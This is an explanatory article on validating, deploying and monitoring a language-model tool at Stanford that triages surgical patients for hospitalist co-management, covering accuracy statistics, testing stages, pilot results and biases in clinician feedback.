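# Deploying a language-model triage assistant in a hospital's electronic health record: validation, monitoring and clinician feedback

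## What a triage assistant in the health record does, and how such tools are tested

A triage assistant is software that sorts patients by how urgently they need care, or by which team should see them. Hospitals have begun to run such software inside the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds each patient's notes, orders, results and schedule. The newest versions use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read what clinicians have written about a patient. They are a form of clinical decision support, a much older type of software that advises clinicians about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them.

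Most older decision support works by rule. A warning appears if a potassium result exceeds a set limit, or if the medication list contains two drugs that interact badly. These rules need data in fixed fields, but much of what matters about a patient has no field. If an anesthetist types that a man gets breathless on one flight of stairs, or that he spent a night in intensive care after his last operation, the rules can't use that information. Programmers can search the notes for keywords, but a search for "heart failure" also finds "no history of heart failure".

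Statistical models trained on past patients improved on hand-written rules while using much the same data. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, report that conventional machine learning dominates risk prediction in emergency departments partly because it performs well on vital signs, laboratory values and administrative data. Language models made the free-text triage note usable as input. They also let a hospital build its own tool by writing criteria in ordinary English instead of training a model on thousands of local cases.

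### One patient's path through the tool

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, will have spinal surgery tomorrow. The triage steps in this example come from *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a tool at Stanford Health Care in California that identifies surgical patients who should also have a hospitalist (a physician who specializes in hospital inpatients) managing their care.

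The software opens the patient's record automatically because her name is on the next day's operating schedule. In an emergency department, the trigger would more likely be her arrival at the desk. The software then fetches the anesthetist's pre-operative note, her current medication list and a few coded fields, such as the location of the operation. The model receives only what the software fetches, so a heart problem mentioned only in a cardiologist's letter from three years ago never reaches it.

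The model then receives the note and the medication list, along with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions that contains the hospital's criteria and is the same for every patient. The model returns a category ("Affirmative", "Maybe" or "Negative") and a short explanation with evidence from the chart, which for this woman would presumably be the atrial fibrillation and the blood thinner. A second call to the model puts the answer into a fixed format that the EHR can store. Ordinary code sets the order of these steps in advance, and the model cannot look up other information or change the steps. Wang and colleagues chose this design because it makes the tool more predictable and easier to audit.

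The result appears on a list of the next day's cases in Epic, the EHR software that Stanford uses. A hospitalist reads the category and the explanation, then selects "Yes" (expects to co-manage this patient) or "No". Selecting "No" opens an optional comment box. The physician can overrule the tool in either direction. The system logs the category, the explanation, the physician's answer and any comment. This is in-workflow feedback, meaning agreement or disagreement that a clinician records in the EHR during ordinary work. It takes a click or two per patient, and the hospital can measure the tool against the physicians' answers.

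The explanation lets a busy physician check the cited evidence quickly, but Saleem and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can raise clinicians' confidence without making the prediction any more correct. They were writing about methods that show which data influenced a statistical model's output. The concern also applies to language models, which write fluent reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones.

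A wrong flag can arise at any step in this process. The anesthetist may not have finished the note when the software fetches it, the criteria may leave out a condition that matters, the surgeon may change the plan overnight, or the physician may click the wrong button. A simple count of disagreements between the tool and the physician does not separate these causes from misreadings by the model.

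### Measuring accuracy

Anyone who wants to score the tool first has to settle which patients really needed the service. That judgment is the reference standard. It can come from a panel of physicians rereading charts, from the treating physician, or from what later happened to the patient, and the choice can change the score considerably. Once it is in place, four measures describe the tool:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients who need the service whom the tool flags.
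- **Specificity** is the share of patients who do not need the service whom the tool leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who need the service.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of unflagged patients who do not need it.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true state and ask what the tool did. The predictive values start from the tool's answer and ask whether it was right, which is the position of a clinician looking at a flag. The difference sounds pedantic until one puts numbers in. Here is the same tool, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, in two groups of 1,000 patients:

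| | 200 patients need the service | 50 patients need the service |
|---|---|---|
| Need it, flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Need it, not flagged | 20 | 5 |
| Do not need it, flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Do not need it, not flagged | 720 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 180/200 = 0.90 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | 720/800 = 0.90 | 855/950 = 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 0.69 | 45/140 = 0.32 |
| Negative predictive value | 720/740 = 0.97 | 855/860 = 0.99 |

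In the first group about seven flags in ten are right. In the second, two out of three are wrong, although nothing about the tool has changed. The patients who don't need the service now outnumber the others nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces more flags than a 90% success rate among the few who do. As a formula, with *p* for the share of patients in need:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

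A hospital that moves a tool from complex spinal surgery to routine day cases should therefore expect more false alarms, even if the model reads every note as well as before. The high negative predictive value can also be misleading, because a tool that flagged nobody in the second group would score 0.95 on that measure. It would also have higher overall accuracy than the real tool, since it would be correct for 950 of the 1,000 patients rather than 900.

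The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is optimistic. They can also shift when the new patients are harder to classify or when their clinicians write notes differently.

Whether a low positive predictive value is a problem depends on what happens when the model flags a patient. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested a language model that screened for infections after surgery. It caught every infection (sensitivity 100%) with a specificity of only 69.4%, and it cut the manual screening workload by 66%. If that 66% is the share of cases the model left unflagged, about 5% of the patients had an infection and roughly one flag in seven was right. This still greatly reduces the work for staff who would otherwise review every chart, but nurses would soon learn to ignore an alarm that interrupted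 them at the bedside and was right equally rarely.

### From old records to controlled trials

Evidence about a triage tool comes in roughly four stages, each slower and more expensive than the one before.

Retrospective validation means testing the tool on the records of past patients. It is quick and puts nobody at risk. A team can run five models on the same 200 charts in an afternoon and compare their outputs with a careful reference standard. But this method can't show how the tool would behave in live use, because a chart pulled months later may include notes written after the tool would have run. It also can't show what a physician would have done with the tool's answer.

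In silent mode, the hospital runs the finished tool on live patients but hides its output from clinicians. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this stage can measure data availability, the amount of missing data, drift in the incoming data, response time and how often alerts would fire. The hospital can also compare the tool's output with clinicians' decisions, which the tool has not influenced. But because clinicians never see the output, the hospital cannot learn from silent mode whether the tool helps anyone.

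In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) describe a model they built to predict whether a heart patient at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, will stay one to three days or longer. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a language model, but the testing problem is the same. Its accuracy was 0.88 on a test set of 302 past cases. The hospital then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions in the first six months of 2024, and its accuracy was 0.776.

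Between testing and live use, the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to about 22%, and sensitivity fell by roughly nine points for both short and long stays. Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the test results, which seems generous. Silent mode still served its purpose, because the hospital learned the live error rate before any clinician had relied on the predictions.

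How long a silent run must last depends on how soon the predicted outcomes are known. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a risk model at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, that runs each morning on the day's cardiology outpatients and stores its scores in the EHR for researchers only. The score estimates the chance of an unplanned hospital stay or death within two years, so fully checking any one morning's scores takes two years. For a tool that sorts the next day's surgical patients, the first outcomes can be known within a day.

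The third stage is limited live use, in which clinicians see the output and may act on it, usually in one department and with a person approving every decision. This shows the hospital whether people open the list, whether they understand the categories and how often they overrule the tool. Accuracy figures become harder to interpret at this stage. A physician who reads "Affirmative" before deciding may agree partly because they saw the tool's answer first, which inflates any score that uses the physician's answer as the reference standard.

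A controlled trial, which compares care with and without the tool, is the only stage of testing that can establish with much confidence whether patients do better. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes two designs for such impact studies. A before-and-after study compares the same hospital before and after the launch, so anything else that changed in those months (staffing, the season, a new protocol) can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. A cluster randomized trial randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals. Randomizing whole units makes sense for decision support, because a physician who uses the tool for one patient may carry habits learned from it over to the next, but it requires many units and a lot of money.

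Some schemes divide testing into more stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes six, adding validation at other sites and in later periods before the silent run, and surveillance after the trial. A tool's validation can also go out of date. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that hospitals consider validating again whenever they change the model, the prompt, the knowledge sources or the interface. This standard is demanding for language-model tools, because a one-sentence edit to the prompt takes a minute and can change the answers for many patients.

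### What early live studies should report

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, an agreed checklist for reporting studies of tools in limited live use. It was developed through repeated survey rounds and a consensus meeting that together involved 151 experts from 18 countries. It applies when the decisions a tool supports affect patients' care, which excludes silent mode (the guideline's term is "shadow mode"). Its 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, are meant to improve reporting of whether the tool is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need.

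A team following the checklist names the exact version of the system and describes its input data, including what happened when data were missing. It says who the users were and what training they had. It reports how often users departed from the tool's recommendations and why, and it lists significant errors with their frequency and apparent causes. If the team changed the tool during the study, it gives the date, the reason and any change in results. The experts disagreed about whether such changes are acceptable, but settled on allowing them at this early stage if the team makes them safely and reports them openly, because early studies are partly meant to improve the tool.

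The checklist does not require a comparison group. Vasey and colleagues reason that small studies usually have too few participants to prove a benefit, and that early studies are meant to answer other questions. They also stress that following the checklist lets readers judge a study but does not make the study good. A hospital can report on all 27 items without showing whether patients did better. Although the experts thought users' trust in the tool was important, the checklist also leaves it out because the field has no accepted way to measure it.

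### How many published studies use real patients

Most research on language models in medicine never reaches any of these stages. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in JAMA, sorted 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and patient stories that clinicians had made up. Almost all the studies (95.4%) made accuracy their main measure, while 4.6% looked at the practicalities of deployment.

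In a newer and much larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The two teams searched for and sorted studies differently, so the increase from 5% to 23% may not be entirely progress. Reviews of single specialties have found shares close to the newer figure. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reports that 24% of 187 studies used real patient data and that the data source was unclear in another 26%.

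*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reviewed 31 studies, of which 32% used real patient data, and most of those were retrospective. Chen and colleagues counted only 19 prospective randomized trials among their 4,609 studies, or about one in 240.

Emergency medicine, where triage is routine, has a somewhat stronger record of testing when all kinds of AI decision support are counted. Of the 20 studies for which Saleem and colleagues had usable information on evaluation, eight reached live or prospective testing and seven stopped at retrospective validation. Their search ended in February 2025 and included many tools without a language model. They describe prospective evaluations of generative language models in emergency departments as scarce.

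## Surgical triage at Stanford: design and tests before release

SCM Navigator is the Stanford tool that would have read the 74-year-old woman's chart. SCM stands for surgical co-management, in which a hospitalist works alongside the surgical team and looks after a patient's other medical problems. A spinal surgeon, for example, may prefer to leave insulin doses and blood thinners to a hospitalist, who manages them every day. The service covers Stanford's neurosurgery, orthopedics, and ear, nose and throat floors, but not intensive care or the other wards.

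Wang and colleagues describe co-management as evidence-based. There is reasonably good evidence that it reduces complications, but much weaker evidence that it improves survival. Rohatgi, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Merits of Surgical Comanagement of Patients With Hip Fracture*, compared 757 hip-fracture admissions before Stanford's service began with 1,495 afterwards. The odds of at least one medical complication were 32% lower in the later group. Length of stay and deaths in hospital did not change, although the later patients had more illnesses to begin with. *Comanagement of surgical patients between neurosurgeons and internal-medicine clinicians* reports fewer complications and readmissions in neurosurgery, but no clear difference in length of stay or mortality.

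Reviews of surgical co-management report mixed results. Shaw, Pelecanos and Mudge (2020), in *Evaluation of Internal Medicine Physician or Multidisciplinary Team Comanagement of Surgical Patients*, pooled 14 studies with 35,800 patients, only one of them a randomized trial. Adding an internal medicine physician alone was not associated with better outcomes, but adding a physician together with a multidisciplinary team was associated with shorter stays and fewer deaths. *The Role of Internal Medicine or Hospitalist Co-Management in Surgical Specialties* covers 22 observational studies, of which 73% found fewer complications and 32% found lower mortality. Finding more patients with the triage tool helps only if those patients benefit from co-management, and the patients whom routine screening misses may benefit least.

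### Why Stanford automated the search

Before the pilot, hospitalists screened the next day's elective surgery patients by hand, opening charts to find those ill enough to need a hospitalist. This took 63 minutes a day. Physicians also used different thresholds, so whether a patient got a hospitalist depended partly on who was screening.

SCM Navigator runs on ChatEHR, Stanford's in-house platform for using language models on patient records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and its "automations", each of which uses a fixed prompt and data query to perform one set task on many records. According to the paper, a task suits an automation when the instructions rarely change, the data are always of the same kind, and someone can check the answers against cases with known labels. Co-management screening fits these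 criteria well because the question is the same every day, most of the information needed to answer it is in two documents, and hospitalists can settle a disputed case by reading the chart.

### From the operating schedule to the hospitalist's list

The tool runs the day before surgery. The anesthetist may have written the pre-operative note up to 30 days earlier, so the model may rely on a month-old account of the patient's health. The medication list is more current. The tool usually misses problems that doctors discover after the operation or in patients admitted through the emergency department, because doctors find them after it has run.

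Some questions need no reading at all. Ordinary code can use scheduling data to pick out outpatient operations, patients who will recover somewhere the service does not cover, and patients of outside physician groups such as the Palo Alto Medical Foundation. These people may be as ill as anyone else on the schedule, but Stanford's co-management hospitalists will not be seeing them. (The rules turned out to have gaps once the tool was live.)

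Wang and colleagues print the full prompts. In the first call, the model reads the patient's documents under a standing instruction to make no assumptions, infer no missing details and use no outside knowledge. The task prompt contains the documents and fourteen numbered criteria. The model must return one of the three labels, a summary of the patient's problems, a direct quote from the note and the number of each criterion met. A hospitalist who doubts an answer can look for the quote in the chart.

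The model's task is to match a chart to a list. The prompt refers to co-management only as "a special medical program", so it doesn't cue the model to apply anything it learned in training about which surgical patients benefit from a hospitalist.

The second call formats the answer for Epic. If it fails, the label defaults to "Maybe", so a person reviews the patient's case.

Sparse documentation pushes the model toward a negative answer instead, because it is instructed to answer no when the chart does not directly support a criterion, and to mention that information may be missing. The formatting step should then put a request for manual review in the first sentence of the explanation. But the label is still "Negative", and a busy physician scanning the list for "Affirmative" could easily miss the request. Labelling these patients "Maybe" would have been a simple way to fix this.

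Wang and colleagues call this an agentic workflow, though the model has very little freedom in it. A self-directing agent would receive a goal and some search tools, then choose which documents to open. It might find the cardiologist's old letter that SCM Navigator never fetches. It might also read different documents on each run, stop too early, or spend ten minutes on a healthy 30-year-old. Testers would have to check its searches as well as its answers.

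With a fixed path, anyone who spots a wrong answer can usually find the fault by comparing the note, the criteria and the model's quote. Stanford gives up some information for this, which seems sensible for a daily screen that ends with a physician's review.

### What counts as eligible

The prompt's criteria, slightly condensed, are these:

| Label | What the chart must show |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | Any one of: stroke or transient ischemic attack; heart failure; coronary artery disease; serious arrhythmia; diabetes; hypertension; dementia; Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis; current treatment with a biologic drug; current cancer medication |
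| Maybe | None of the above, but any one of: active cancer; hypertension described as well controlled; three or more other serious conditions, such as sleep apnea, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or an autoimmune disorder; past cancer that still requires medication or may raise the risk of clots |
| Negative | None of these |

The prompt is based on a published list of sixteen criteria with their sources. For eleven of them, the list cites the same randomized trial, a study of hip and knee replacement published by Huddleston and colleagues in 2004. Nine are based wholly or partly on the experience of Stanford's co-management faculty. The list is a reasonable local policy, but another hospital could reasonably choose different criteria.

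The printed prompt leaves out chronic kidney disease (including dialysis), though it is on the list. This may matter little in practice, since most people with failing kidneys also have diabetes or high blood pressure and would qualify anyway. The prompt also includes "chronic metabolic syndrome (CMY)" beside two kinds of heart failure, which looks like a mistake for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle.

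The way the criteria handle high blood pressure is a bigger problem. Any hypertension makes a patient "Affirmative" under criterion 5. Criterion 12 makes a patient with well-controlled hypertension a "Maybe", but only if the patient meets none of the earlier criteria. Every patient with hypertension meets criterion 5, so criterion 12, read literally, can never apply. A model's output therefore depends on whether it applies the criteria literally or infers their intention, and different models may differ on this. High blood pressure is so common among older surgical patients that this ambiguity could affect a large share of the list.

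### The test on 232 past cases

For retrospective validation, the team assembled 232 past cases. Three reviewers read the charts, and their consensus on whether each patient was eligible served as the reference standard. The target was 90% agreement. The team ran the workflow with five OpenAI models and also scored the yes-or-no decisions that physicians had made on the same kind of case during routine work. Physicians could not answer "Maybe", so the team counted the tool's "Maybe" answers as positive.

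The physicians' routine triage had an accuracy of 0.75, a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 1.0. They never selected a patient whom the reviewers thought ineligible, and they passed over almost half of those whom the reviewers thought eligible. These three figures also fix the share of eligible patients, *p*:

0.75 = 0.55 × *p* + 1.0 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.56

If that share holds for all 232 cases, about 129 patients were eligible, and the physicians picked roughly 71 of them and did not pick the other 58. The same calculation with the published figures for GPT-4o mini, one of the five models, gives a share of about 38%. The two shares cannot both be right for the same set of patients. The physicians' decisions may have been available for only some of the cases, or one of the figures may be wrong.

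The discrepancy matters because a tool with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a positive predictive value of 0.92 if 56% of patients are eligible and 0.85 if 38% are. Both shares are also higher than a hospital would expect in a group with many healthy day cases.

Stanford released the tool with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, which generates intermediate working before it answers. With o3-mini, the tool missed far fewer eligible patients than the physicians had but produced a few more false positives. In the team's early results, its accuracy against the hospitalists' consensus was 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 96%, which extends below the 90% target. An interval that wide would be expected from about 120 cases, so the figure may come from an earlier and smaller set.

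Wang and colleagues weighed accuracy against cost and speed when they chose the model. For this task, accuracy should probably matter far more than the other two. Shah and colleagues note that a reasoning model takes longer, but the delay hardly matters because nobody is waiting at a screen for tomorrow's list. Cost matters little too. An average query to Stanford's chat assistant, which often includes years of records, costs 16 cents. Even if each of SCM Navigator's two calls per patient cost as much, screening 35 patients would cost about $11 a day. Speed and cost would matter more in an emergency department, or if the model screened every inpatient every morning.

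The comparison with physicians somewhat overstates the tool's advantage. The reviewers could take their time over each chart and discuss the doubtful ones, while the physicians making routine decisions worked through a list among their other duties. The physicians' specificity of 1.0 also suggests that they applied a stricter threshold than the reviewers did, perhaps because hospitalists have limited time. They may have deliberately left some of the 58 "missed" patients to the surgeons because those patients were stable. The test still shows that routine decisions differed greatly from the department's considered view, which is a good argument for some kind of systematic screen.

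### Tuning and testing on the same cases

The main weakness of the pre-release evidence is that the team refined the prompt on the same 232 cases that supplied the scores. The paper describes no held-out set, meaning cases kept aside until the prompt was final. Each time someone reads the errors, rewords a criterion and runs the test again, the score can rise because the new wording is better or merely because it suits those particular charts. If a team keeps revising until the score passes 90%, that score is weaker evidence of how the prompt will perform on new cases than the same score on a held-out set would be.

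Parts of the prompt look like repairs of this sort. The dementia criterion includes a warning in bold not to confuse dementia with anxiety, depression or insomnia. The arrhythmia criterion excludes patients who have only premature ventricular contractions, which are common, mostly harmless extra heartbeats. Both repairs are medically sound and should work just as well on new patients. A repair that matched one reviewer's view of an unusual case would raise the test score by the same amount but wouldn't help with later patients, so readers can't distinguish the two kinds of repair from the score alone.

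Choosing among five models on these cases adds a smaller bias. If all five had a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone would spread their scores on 232 cases with a standard deviation of about two percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 232) ≈ 0.02). The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the top model would appear about 92% accurate. Real models tend to make errors on the same charts, which reduces this bias, but a lead of a point or two is still weak grounds for preferring one model to another.

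The team's decision not to hold back cases for a final test is defensible. Wang and colleagues accurately call the 232 cases a "development dataset", and a written prompt with fourteen criteria can hold far less detail about individual cases than a statistical model with thousands of adjustable weights. A held-out test would have given a sound estimate of accuracy, but not a very informative one. With 150 cases for development and 82 for the final test, a measured accuracy of 92% would have had a margin of error of about six points either way.

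The better remedy was to have physicians label a hundred new charts after the prompt was final. This would have shown whether the score held up on new cases, but it would have taken more of the three physicians' time. The team instead relied on the live pilot for new cases. The pilot supplied plenty, but the physicians who judged them had seen the tool's answer, which made their judgments a weaker reference standard.

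### Straight into live use at one hospital

Wang and colleagues describe no silent phase between the chart test and the release. Running the tool for a couple of weeks with its output hidden would have tested it on the real schedule, which included outpatient cases, unfinished notes and patients from other medical groups. It would also have provided a record of what hospitalists decided without seeing the tool's answers.

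The team could reply that, in the planned workflow, the hospitalist makes the decision after comparing the tool's output with their own chart review. A false flag wastes a minute or two of the hospitalist's time. If the tool misses a patient, the hospitalist should still find them in the manual review, and the surgeons can ask for a hospitalist later if the patient develops problems. Because the tool can do so little harm, going live early under supervision is easier to defend than it would be for a tool that cancelled appointments or discharged people.

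This defence depends on hospitalists continuing to do the manual review that the tool is meant to reduce. Wang and colleagues report that many physicians who left no feedback still used SCM Navigator as an initial screen. A physician who opens only the flagged charts cannot catch a wrong "Negative".

All the cases came from Stanford, as did the hospitalists who supplied the criteria and the consensus. The test therefore measured whether a model could apply one department's view to notes in that hospital's style, which was the right test for Stanford's purposes. Another hospital would have to write its own criteria, label its own charts and repeat the comparison, and it should not expect the same numbers.

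### When the vendor withdraws the model

Stanford may already have had to repeat the comparison. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to remove o3-mini from its Azure cloud service on August 2 and o4-mini, the suggested replacement, in October. Wang and colleagues do not say which company's cloud runs their tool, so the August date may not apply to it. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, last changed on August 21, still listed surgical co-management among seven automations. Hospitals that buy directly from the developer face similar deadlines. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o mini.

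Shah and colleagues keep a labelled test set for each automation and rerun it whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model, so the 232 cases remain useful after the original model is chosen. But if the team revised the prompt to correct o3-mini's mistakes, those cases may slightly favour o3-mini over its successor. A better model could score lower at first simply because it handles the hypertension criteria differently. Shah and colleagues also add clinicians' verdicts from live use to the test sets, which supplies cases the team did not use when writing the prompt.

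## Surgical triage at Stanford: performance in live use

SCM Navigator went live on September 22, 2025. By February 2026 it had sorted 6,193 surgical cases and flagged 1,582 of them as "Affirmative" or "Maybe". Stanford invited 16 hospitalists to record whether they agreed, and 14 responded. Their 1,077 verdicts cover 17% of the cases.

Those verdicts are the reference standard for the live phase. The supplement to the paper by Wang and colleagues gives the number of cases and the rate of agreement for each label, which is enough to rebuild the full table:

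| Tool's label | Cases triaged | Cases with a verdict | Physician chose "Yes" | Physician chose "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 (30%) | 272 | 163 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 (34%) | 12 | 40 |
| Flagged (both of the above) | 1,582 | 487 (31%) | 284 | 203 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 (13%) | 19 | 571 |
| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 (17%) | 303 | 774 |

The tool therefore had 284 true positives, 203 false positives, 19 false negatives and 571 true negatives. Sensitivity was 284/303, or 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.96), and specificity was 571/774, or 0.74 (0.71 to 0.77). The positive predictive value was 284/487, or 0.58, and the negative predictive value was 571/590, or 0.97.

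The paper's text gives some different figures: 23% flagged instead of 26%, 163 false positives instead of 203, and, in one place, a specificity of 78%. Leaving out the "Maybe" cases reproduces all three exactly, so this looks like a counting error. *Creation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Screen Surgical Patients*, a later poster by Pandya, Liang and colleagues from the same team, covers 28 more cases and agrees with the table, with 25.5% flagged, a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 73.8%.

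The "Maybe" label was of little use. The model used it for one case in forty, perhaps because the two hypertension criteria conflicted. Among the "Maybe" cases with verdicts, the hospitalists wanted 12 of the patients and did not want the other 40.

In an interim count from the same pilot, the tool flagged 52% of the first 2,453 cases, and its specificity was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the final count. If the final totals include those cases unchanged, the tool flagged only 302 of the next 3,740 patients, or 8%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The team had traced most of the early false positives to problems such as outpatients on the list, so the team presumably either tightened the exclusion rules during the pilot or removed those flags from the final count. Either way, hospitalists who used the list in its first weeks saw far more false flags than the final specificity suggests.

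Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in six months of use. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff might not file a report about the triage tool when a patient without a hospitalist has a difficult recovery. Wang and colleagues leave the effect on complications, length of stay and physicians' time to later studies. In August 2026, Shah Lab's page gave a figure for each of the other six automations, such as hours saved or charts avoided, but none for surgical co-management.

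### One physician's decision replaced the consensus

On the 232 charts in the pre-release test, the tool produced only a few false positives. In live use, physicians said "No" to 203 of the 487 flags they judged. The team had also changed the reference standard, from the three reviewers' consensus to the decision of whichever hospitalist was working through the list that day, so these rejections don't necessarily mean that the model performed poorly on real patients. In the earlier test, physicians making routine decisions of this kind had missed 45% of the eligible patients.

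Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are eligible, and the tool flags exactly those 300. Physicians like these say "Yes" to 165 of the 300 and "No" to the other 135, as well as to all 700 ineligible patients. If the physicians' answers are treated as correct, the tool has 135 false positives and a specificity of 700/835, or 0.84, even though it made no mistakes.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications Resulting from Use*, derives the general formula for a test's apparent specificity against an imperfect reference standard. For a flawless tool and physicians who never select an ineligible patient, it reduces to this, with *p* for the share of eligible patients:

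apparent specificity = (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × (1 − physicians' sensitivity))

The flawless tool's score depends heavily on *p*. It would score 0.90 if 20% of patients were eligible, but 0.69 if 50% were, which is lower than SCM Navigator's score. The new standard of comparison could therefore explain anywhere from a small part of the fall in specificity to all of it.

The flawless tool would also have a positive predictive value of only 165/300, or 0.55, whatever the share of eligible patients. SCM Navigator's value of 0.58 therefore does not show that the model got four flags in ten wrong.

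A tool that missed the same 135 patients as the physicians would be worse but would score better, with no false positives and a specificity of 1.0.

Sherwin also gives formulas for calculating true figures from apparent ones. In one example, a test with an apparent specificity of 0.80 has a true specificity of 1.00, because the reference standard catches only three-quarters of the patients with the disease. The formulas assume that the test and the reference standard make their mistakes independently, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists the same condition for three older correction methods. The formulas probably don't suit Stanford's numbers, because the tool and the physicians both relied on the anesthetist's note, and the physicians could see the tool's answer.

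Errors in a reference standard usually make a tool look less accurate than it is if they are independent of the tool's own errors. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes a classifier that finds 80% of positive cases but appears to find only 50%, because the reference standard mislabels a tenth of the positive cases and a tenth of the negative ones. If the tool and the reference standard make the same errors, the tool can look more accurate than it is, because those errors count as agreement.

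It is also unclear how closely physicians' "Yes" and "No" clicks match what happened to patients. Shah and colleagues report that the co-management service saw only half of the candidates physicians had confirmed. Pandya and colleagues write that later in the same hospital stay, surgical teams referred many of the patients physicians had first declined. Those patients still count as false positives in the table, though in hindsight the tool was arguably right about them.

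### Physicians could see the tool's answer

The hospitalists saw the tool's label before giving their verdicts, so some of their agreement may reflect its influence. Experiments suggest this influence can be strong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital ward.

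Working conditions also seem to affect how much people rely on AI suggestions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions under time pressure. People with more professional experience relied on the suggestions less, though the paper adds that they may also ignore good advice. Stanford's hospitalists are specialists in the decision they were making, which should protect them somewhat, but they were making it between other duties and may have been short of time.

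Training in AI does not appear to reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted the chatbot, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

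Being influenced by a good tool often helps. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's opinion, while those who saw it from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant overall, but the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

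If a hospital asked physicians to commit to a decision before seeing the label, it would get a much better reference standard, but judging by Everett and colleagues' results, some of the actual decisions might be slightly worse. Hiding the label on a random tenth of cases would be a reasonable compromise.

There is some evidence that physicians in ordinary practice are less suggestible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's output from those of physicians who had not. The trial also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. But that analysis tested for a systematic change across whole notes, so it could easily have missed a small influence on a yes-or-no decision about a borderline patient.

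The Stanford physicians rejected 42% of the flags they judged, so they clearly did not always defer to the tool. They agreed with 97% of the negatives, but the label's influence on those judgments is harder to rule out. A physician can reject a flag after checking the quoted evidence, but to overrule a "Negative", they have to open the patient's chart and find evidence themselves. If the tool and the physician both miss a patient, that patient counts as a true negative.

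If just 20 of the 571 agreed negatives were actually eligible, sensitivity would fall from 0.94 to 284/323, or 0.88. The visible label therefore probably inflates the tool's sensitivity most. The label and the stricter physicians have opposite effects on specificity, and the published counts are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

### Flagged patients got more feedback

The physicians left verdicts on 30% of the "Affirmative" cases and 34% of the "Maybe" cases, but on only 13% of the "Negative" ones. This produces verification bias, which arises when some kinds of output are checked more often than others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking mainly positive results overstates sensitivity, because few missed patients are found, and understates specificity, because most correct negatives go uncounted.

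*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan has a sensitivity of 50/55 (91%) and a specificity of 35/60 (58%).

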